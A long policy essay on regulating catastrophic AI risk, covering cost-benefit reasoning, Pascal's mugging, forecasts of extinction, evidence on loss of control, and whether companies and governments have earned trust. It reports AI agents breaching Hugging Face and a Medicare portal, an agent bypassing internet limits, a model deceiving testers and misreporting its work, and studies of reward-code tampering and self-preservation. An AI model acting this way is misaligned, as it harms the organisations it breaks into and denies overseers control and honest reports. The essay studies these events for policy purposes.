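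Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposed adding catastrophic and existential risk to Circular A-4. Agencies would quantify these risks, and would have to explain in words why a policy made sense whenever the result depended on a small chance of an enormous loss. He also wanted an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field.

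Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers ever face deep uncertainty. They have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and he argues that any choice implies a probability. A commuter may insist that nobody can put odds on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but if she takes the train, she must think the odds are low. This is true, but we can infer very little from a choice. If a senator votes on cost-benefit grounds for the $1 billion law in the worked example, we can infer only that she expects it to cut the risk by more than about 3 in 10 million.

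The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. A January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old text, which OMB did in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies are therefore using the instructions that Farber criticised. Graham and Noe (2026), who worked in the White House's regulatory review office under President George W. Bush, expect some of the Biden-era changes to return in modified form. The circular covers agency rules, not bills in Congress, so it would matter for AI mainly after Congress had told an agency to write rules, perhaps for audits.

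### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The main objection to multiplying probabilities by stakes is that a tiny probability of a vast outcome can outweigh everything else. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything they could lose. One problem is that the same argument works equally well for a rival god who punishes people for taking Pascal's bet.

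Pascal's mugging is a version without infinities. An unarmed stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises to save a million lives by magic if she hands it over. She thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance he is telling the truth, so she refuses. He then promises to save a quadrillion quadrillion lives. If her estimate stays the same, the expected number of lives saved is now a quadrillion, so by expected value she should give him the wallet. Critics of AI safety sometimes suspect that the case for it works the same way, using the enormous harm of human extinction to outweigh a tiny probability.

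A simple defence is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has let agencies do this with small and uncertain risks of disaster in some circumstances, but he also shows a difficulty with it. Most people would rather have a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives than be certain of saving one. If the chance then drops slightly and the number of lives rises enormously, the new gamble seems better again. Accepting every step like this eventually means preferring a minuscule chance of saving a gigantic number of people to saving one person for certain. A threshold avoids that conclusion, but anyone who uses one has to explain why a particular small drop in probability should be rejected when the earlier ones were accepted.

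A threshold also misses small risks that add up. A regulator who ignored any risk below one in a million would ignore 10,000 models that each had a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe, even though together they would carry a risk of about 0.5%.

Bigger promises deserve more suspicion. A stranger who says he can save ten lives might be a doctor, but one who says he can save a quadrillion is almost certainly lying or deluded. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it more than ten times less believable, the expected value falls as the promise grows, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Phillips-Robins relies partly on this reasoning when he asks agencies for an explanation in words as well as a calculation.

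### Fat tails

Very large losses can also cause problems when there is no mugger. People's heights cluster around the average, so nobody is nine feet tall, but stock prices sometimes change by extreme amounts. The biggest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but it would have been around 16% if price changes were distributed like heights. The distribution of price changes has fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve.

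Suppose disasters that are ten times as deadly are only five times as rare:

- 1,000 deaths, with a chance of 1 in 50 a year: 20 expected deaths
- 10,000 deaths, with a chance of 1 in 250 a year: 40 expected deaths
- 100,000 deaths, with a chance of 1 in 1,250 a year: 80 expected deaths

The worst disasters contribute the most to total harm, and they are the least likely to appear in any record. Pandemics and wars seem to follow this pattern. If AI accidents do too, the average harm from the first hundred will be a poor guide to the danger.

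The economist Martin Weitzman took this further for climate change. Scientists estimate about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the tail of the probability distribution is thin, warming above six degrees is very unlikely, but if it is fat, the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1%. Weitzman proved that, with a fat enough tail and the usual assumptions about how much people dislike losing consumption, the expected loss is infinite. In that case, society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

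William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, most importantly that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued things that way would also spend nearly everything it had to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, and no society does. Even so, Farber quotes him recommending that governments pay an "insurance premium" against climate tipping points, although he admits that it is hard to say how large the premium should be.

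Capping the value placed on the loss avoids an infinite result, but somebody has to choose the cap. The judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion for 340 million Americans and $80 quadrillion for 8 billion people. Removing a one in a million risk of extinction is worth $600 million, $3.4 billion or $80 billion, depending on which cap is used.

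### Where the objection bites

Any one of these limits is enough to block a Pascal's mugging. A one in a trillion chance of saving 340 million Americans is worth $3,400 at $10 million a life, so a government that counts only its living citizens would spend little on it. If the government also counted ten quadrillion future people, the same chance would be worth $100 billion. A cost-benefit case that leaves out future generations is therefore much harder to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, though it also gives much less support for extreme sacrifices.

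Homeowners insure against fires that have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, so a catastrophe with that probability isn't Pascalian. Reducing a risk by 1 in 10,000 is also ordinary, since economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of about that size. Traffic engineers and pollution regulators work with even smaller risks, but they can count crashes and illnesses. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, so if a law is expected to reduce the risk by only one in a million, a legislator should ask for a believable account of how it would prevent a disaster.

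The objection is strongest at the break-even point of 3 in 10 million, because nobody can judge the effect of an AI law that finely. A sponsor might argue that her bill is worth $1 billion because no one can rule out that it would cut the risk by 3 in 10 million. That is how the mugger wants his victim to reason, and an opponent can reply that no one can rule out an equally large increase.

Whether the objection succeeds depends more on the particular law than on the size of the danger. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, a particular bill may have no credible effect on it. Independent audits could plausibly reduce it, because an auditor can find a fault that the developer missed. A halt could reduce the danger much more, but it could also plausibly increase it.

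## How likely is catastrophe, and how firm are the estimates?

Researchers have asked experts and forecasters several times since 2022 how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the answers range from 0% to 100%. The answers differ partly because the questions covered different disasters over different periods.

### Estimates of extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the participants were experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. According to Longterm Wiki, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, and their views hardly converged over four months of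 debate.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ* on the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The question sets no deadline and includes futures in which billions of people are alive but no longer in charge, so the answers aren't comparable with the tournament's.

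Supporters of regulation sometimes say that a majority of experts fear an AI catastrophe, but whether the AI Impacts survey supports this depends on how high a probability counts as fear. The survey asked about extinction in four ways, and the median answer was always 5% or more, so at least half of respondents gave at least 5%. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to DailyAI, so it was a majority for only some wordings. A median of 5% also means that most of these researchers think extinction is unlikely.

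*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an attempt to ask 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Their agreement with worried researchers adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including writing about this debate.

Some researchers have asked for opinions instead of probabilities. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 people in his sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures total 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be real and still be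 overstated.

Field found that people who thought of future AI as a controllable tool tended to know less about AI safety research, and he suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism. The link is weak, since familiarity with one central concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also be reversed, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents' views barely changed after Field gave them a short article to read.

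### Estimates of smaller catastrophes

For most of the bills before Congress, the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction is more relevant than the chance of extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about it in late 2025. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by late 2030. The experts rated the risks they knew about in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers.

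If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much lower, from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe.

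The newer figures are easy to misread. A single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so an expert who gave a high number may have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack rather than mass death. An average can also be misleading. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 80%, the average is 12.5%, which none of them gave. The 18 chances can't be added together, because the same event could count under several headings.

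Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. If a catastrophe cost only the minimum $100 billion, that reduction of 9.5 percentage points would avoid an expected $9.5 billion in losses over five years. At the invented prices for the ladder of policies, disclosure duties and audits would together cost $5 billion over the same period. But Saeri and colleagues left the safeguards vague, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and a legislator can't assume that any particular bill would achieve the full reduction.

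### The sceptics and the concerned

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI threatened humanity and 11 who were worried about it, and had them work through their differences in April and May 2023. The institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, quotes 25% and 0.1% for the same two groups, but on either pair of figures the estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

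Lohn summarises the reasons for the disagreement. The concerned group was impressed by the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. Such a difference over method can keep people from agreeing even after they have spent weeks reading the same papers.

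The groups also had different backgrounds. All the concerned participants were experts in a relevant field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. That would favour the sceptics if skill at short-range forecasting carried over to AI, but superforecasters have a poor record on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, those in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they gave a 9.7% chance to a set of test results that AI systems later achieved. The experts underestimated progress too, so all estimates from 2022 and 2023 are better read as a record of opinion at the time than as current forecasts.

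How much these errors should change a sceptic's estimate of extinction depends on how likely she originally thought powerful AI was. Suppose her 0.12% came from a 50% chance that anyone builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2100, multiplied by a 0.24% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If she becomes certain that somebody will build it, her estimate only doubles, to 0.24%. To get from 0.12% to 20% by raising the first probability alone, she would have had to start with a 0.6% chance of such AI by 2100. So her mistake about the speed of progress can explain most of the gap only if she originally thought powerful AI almost impossible this century. Faster progress might also leave less time to develop safeguards, which would raise the second probability, but she would need a separate argument for that.

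The worried side made mistakes of its own. The tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides how much the person giving it knows. He imagines a six-sided die with three hidden faces. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Someone who wants to know whether a star will come up can ask several questions:

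- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One face in six certainly has one, so the belief is 1/6.
- How far does the evidence leave room for a star? Two faces are certainly blank and the other four could all have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6.
- How much is unknown? Three faces are hidden, so the ignorance is 3/6, which is the gap between belief and plausibility.
- How likely is a star? One visible face in three has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

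Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C / (C + N). For the die, the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the probability is 1/3.

Two experts can then report the same probability for very different reasons.

| | Expert A: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | Expert B: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
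|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 0.996 |
| Probability | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 |

Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Expert A claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of luck, like drawing a heart from a full deck. More research wouldn't change her estimate, so a legislator who trusts her has no reason to wait for it. Expert B has almost no evidence either way, and more evidence could move her estimate almost anywhere. A legislator who hears from her has a strong reason to pay for research and require disclosure, but a weaker basis for expensive measures that are hard to undo. If both experts say only "25%", the legislator can't tell which kind of advice she is getting.

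The sceptics and the concerned group might even agree about the evidence for catastrophe, with the sceptics just much more confident that they have evidence against it. Lohn shows how this could happen using three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, while [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%, even though belief is the same in both. Lohn doubts that this explains the groups' different estimates, since the participants' reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence on both sides, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

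His formula is weak because it relies on the hidden faces resembling the visible ones. An expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, say [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100%, which is absurd. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes avoids that result but raises Expert B's probability from 25% to about 50%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on the convention used to deal with it.

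Plausibility can also mislead. Lohn expects large plausibility figures to encourage "more aggressive policy action", but ignorance alone can produce a large figure. The plausibility that a worldwide halt would cause a catastrophe is also high, because nobody has tried one. Lohn admits that experts who put numbers on belief and plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable. He advises legislators who hear a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

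### The evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, tried to answer both questions for the loss of human control over AI. They chose eight properties that AI systems would probably need to escape human control, and examined 19 experimental studies of those properties. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

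| Property | What it means | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning, acting and using tools without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training measures success | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
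| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | 2 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing facts about itself and its circumstances, and using them | 6 | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious flaws. It isn't a probability estimate, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as "unlikely". Replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagreed.

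The reward hacking studies show why the verdicts are cautious. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that got progressively easier to cheat at. Some models rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under 1% of trials, but further training didn't stop it completely. The result is worrying, though developers might never train a model on such a series by accident. The self-preservation experiments have a similar problem, because one put the models in a crisis where they could protect their goal only by doing harm.

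All three raters have ties to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. This may have biased them, but their conclusion was not dramatic. Most of the properties would drop to speculative under stricter scoring, while agency and strategic deception would rise to highly plausible under more generous scoring.

The review is also dated, since it covers models released up to mid-2025. The July attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence, because the agents harmed a real company outside their test. But the attack doesn't show that the agents had a goal of avoiding shutdown or could keep running without their developer's computers.

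### From loss of control to extinction

Even excellent evidence for all eight properties wouldn't be enough to estimate the probability of extinction. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it. Estimating the risk requires describing each step from the capability to the harm and judging how likely each step is. Uuk and colleagues don't attempt this, and they say there is no tested model of how the eight properties combine.

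The last step, to extinction, may be the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some people might survive the collapse of civilisation. An AI system that wrecked governments and economies would need some further means of killing everyone left. So a person could consistently think that loss of control is fairly likely and extinction very unlikely.

Laboratory evidence can still change an estimate. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that researchers are 1.5 times as likely to catch models deceiving their testers if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Finding such deception would then raise a 0.38% estimate to about 0.57%, a 3% estimate to about 4.4%, and a 20% estimate to about 27%. Everybody should become more worried, but they would still disagree about as much as before.

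A lack of evidence wouldn't prove safety. The most convincing test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would be to let it try, and no responsible researcher would do that. Evidence about the most dangerous properties may therefore stay weak.

### Is "low probability" accurate?

Calling extinction from AI "low-probability" is fair if the label only means "much less likely than not". Even the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century at 20%. The label is misleading if it means experts agree the chance is negligible, because many don't. For the smaller catastrophes that statutes cover, the label has little support. Saeri's experts gave roughly a one in five chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would do harm far above SB 53's thresholds within five years. "Disputed probability" would be more accurate in both cases.

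The dispute over how likely extinction is matters less for some policies than its size suggests. The table spreads each group's estimate over the years to 2100, uses the invented costs for the ladder of policies, and counts extinction as a loss of $1,000 trillion. On these assumptions, audits are worthwhile if the annual risk is above about 0.0006%, and a halt is worthwhile if it is above about 0.043%.

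| Group | Chance by 2100 | Average chance per year | Audits worthwhile? | Halt worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.0016% | Yes | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.005% | Yes | No |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.039% | Yes | No, but only just |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | 0.29% | Yes | Yes |

On these figures, a sceptic and a worried expert should both vote for audits, even though their estimates differ more than a hundredfold. This conclusion depends on the example's assumption that audits remove 15% of the danger.

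Some observations should change each side's estimates. Many near-term events won't, because the most and least worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament largely agreed about 45 shorter-range questions. Sceptics who doubt the danger mainly because sweeping changes are slow should raise their estimates if AI transforms the physical economy within a few years. They should also raise them if AI systems keep evading correction in ordinary use after developers have tried hard to stop it. The concerned group should lower its estimates if testers can reliably find faults that colleagues have deliberately hidden in very capable models, or if progress stalls well short of human ability. A few years without major incidents should reassure this group only slightly, because the systems it fears most don't exist yet.

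## Have companies and governments earned the trust placed in them?

The record since 2023 gives some evidence about whether developers notice dangerous behaviour in time and whether governments step in if they don't. Deserving trust requires ability as well as good intentions, so a well-meaning company that can't keep track of its own AI agents doesn't deserve it.

### Promises since 2023

In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including promises to have independent experts help test their models before release and to guard the files that make up a trained model against theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed about keeping its promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for guarding model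 files was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers could score only what companies had made public, and security teams have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences. But outsiders can't check such a promise, so they have no evidence that they can rely on it. OpenAI's high score was also a poor guide to how well it could control its agents, which went on to break into other organisations' systems in 2026.

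Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling more dangerous models. It pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

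Anthropic openly made a reasonable argument for the change, that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is in a close race. Anyone who had counted on the pledge learned that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it thinks it would lose too much by keeping it.

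### How the breaches came to light

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

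A breach in Australia took much longer to surface. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved unpublished data. In November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which make it possible to build a fairly exact timeline. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

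| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after searching through past tests and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
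| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. During that time it published its report on Hugging Face. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting makes the choice of a public inbox harder to defend, though it doesn't show that Altman knew of the breach.

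Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have reported such a breach within days.

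Orr's description of what a competitor would have done is weak evidence. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public may have waited more than three months to hear of the earliest breach.

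In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other advocacy groups complained that AI companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" (ARI, 2026). The groups were asking for a law, which gave them an interest in making the complaint, but it had some basis. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least a month, and the public still hadn't heard of it.

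### What the companies did next

The companies' defenders also have a good deal of evidence. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate it. This allowed METR to report a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. By October OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

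Both companies also slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Pauses are better evidence than apologies, because a company that doesn't care about safety can easily apologise but has little reason to leave expensive computers idle.

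OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best single piece of evidence for trust. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its own testers found that it deceived people more than the previous version did and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also improved in some ways, such as giving up less easily on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*), so OpenAI held back a product with real attractions. Anthropic released a new model the same day.

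A sceptic can point out that OpenAI plans to keep training the same underlying model for later versions. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure when it made the decision. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from conscience rather than pressure. If most of it came from pressure, people who trust the company are partly relying on that pressure continuing.

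### Self-correction or luck?

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but how reassuring that is depends on what kept the harm small. If a developer's monitoring stopped an agent before it could do worse, that is evidence that the safeguards work, but if the agent wasn't trying to do anything worse, the outcome was mostly luck.

OpenAI corrected itself when it cancelled the release, because it found the fault before any customer used the model. The outcome of the Hugging Face attack looks more like luck. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scoring them. If they had been trying to destroy data, OpenAI would apparently have found out no sooner, since it didn't identify them until a week after the attack had ended.

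The outcome of the Medicare breach was even luckier. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. But nobody at OpenAI noticed it for up to 54 days, which was long enough for far greater damage. At the hearing, OpenAI accepted that nobody might ever have discovered the breach without its email. The disclosure counts in favour of OpenAI's honesty, but the delay casts doubt on everyone's ability to detect such breaches, including the Australian government's.

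OpenAI seems to be getting faster at detecting odd behaviour, and has introduced monitoring intended to flag it within 15 minutes. When an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run and disclosed the incident within about five days, judging by the dates in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But its restrictions had failed again, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

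### Governments under the same test

People who want regulation also trust governments to understand the technology, act in time and punish companies that misbehave. The Medicare case tests all three assumptions.

The Australian government did poorly on technical capacity. Services Australia didn't detect the breach, and its security fell short of current best practice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. The government acted faster than OpenAI once it had the email, but the warning took about nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute, which exists to deal with this kind of problem. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach, and OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after it had found the breach.

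No sanction followed. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government about such breaches.

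The government responded fairly quickly, ordering a review in September and accepting all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Albanese promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendation on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The bill is due next year. The government also kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations deal with what went wrong.

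So even if companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, it doesn't follow that officials would have done the job well. But a single senator got the government's internal emails published, including messages that embarrassed it. She had no comparable way to obtain OpenAI's, so the public still knows much more about the government's nine days than about the company's 29.

### How far one failure should move trust

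Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 90% chance that a developer is reliable. Reliable developers fail to report an incident promptly 10% of the time, and unreliable ones 50% of the time. (All these inputs are invented.) She then learns that this developer reported an incident late. In a group of 1,000 similar developers that each had one incident:

- 900 would be reliable, and 90 of those would report late
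- 100 would be unreliable, and 50 of those would report late

Of the 140 late reporters, 90 are reliable, so her confidence should fall from 90% to 90/140, or about 64%. She should still think the developer is probably reliable, but now put the chance that its next report is late at 24%, up from 14%. A second late report would lower her confidence to about 26%.

Prompt reports would restore her trust slowly. After the first late report, one prompt report would raise her confidence from 64% to 76%, a second to 85% and a third to 91%. She needs three prompt reports to make up for one late one because even unreliable developers report promptly half the time, so a prompt report is weaker evidence about a developer than a late one.

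The calculation assumes that each report is separate evidence. If several late reports came from one badly organised review, she should count them as closer to a single failure. It also assumes that she hears about every incident. A developer that never looked for breaches would have no late reports, and would seem more reliable than one that searched its records and reported what it found. OpenAI's late report should lower her trust in OpenAI, but she shouldn't trust a competitor more just because it has reported nothing.

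In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) found a similar pattern in people's reactions. He and his colleagues gave students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how each would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic gave several reasons, including that an accident is a much more definite event than a year of safe operation, and that people who already distrust a company tend to avoid contact that might change their minds.

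Later researchers mostly confirmed the pattern but found limits to it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news, but people also interpreted the news to fit their existing beliefs. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that the size of this gap depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous the industry seemed.

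The legislator's calculation suggests that Slovic's pattern, sometimes taken as a sign that the public is unfair to industry, can be quite reasonable if failures distinguish bad companies from good ones better than successes do. Interpreting everything to fit an existing belief is harder to defend. Someone who already admires OpenAI may see the cancelled release only as proof of its care, while someone who distrusts it may see only proof that its models are dangerous, and each ignores half of the evidence.

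### What the polls measure

Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked how much they trusted them, 3% answered "a lot", 21% "some", 29% "not so much" and 45% "none at all", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, as Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports.

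These answers measure how much people trust companies, which may be more or less than the companies deserve. Most respondents have never read an incident report. Distrust also came before this year's breaches. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of 1,001 people surveyed that July didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. A think tank that favours caution about AI commissioned that survey, and the question was different, so the two results don't show whether trust has risen or fallen. They do suggest that the 74% who had little or no trust in September were not simply reacting to the summer's news.

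Small changes in wording can greatly affect poll results. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the following month, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, though 57% called AI bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). These results are compatible, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. Quoting only the 73% makes the public sound more convinced of the danger than it is.

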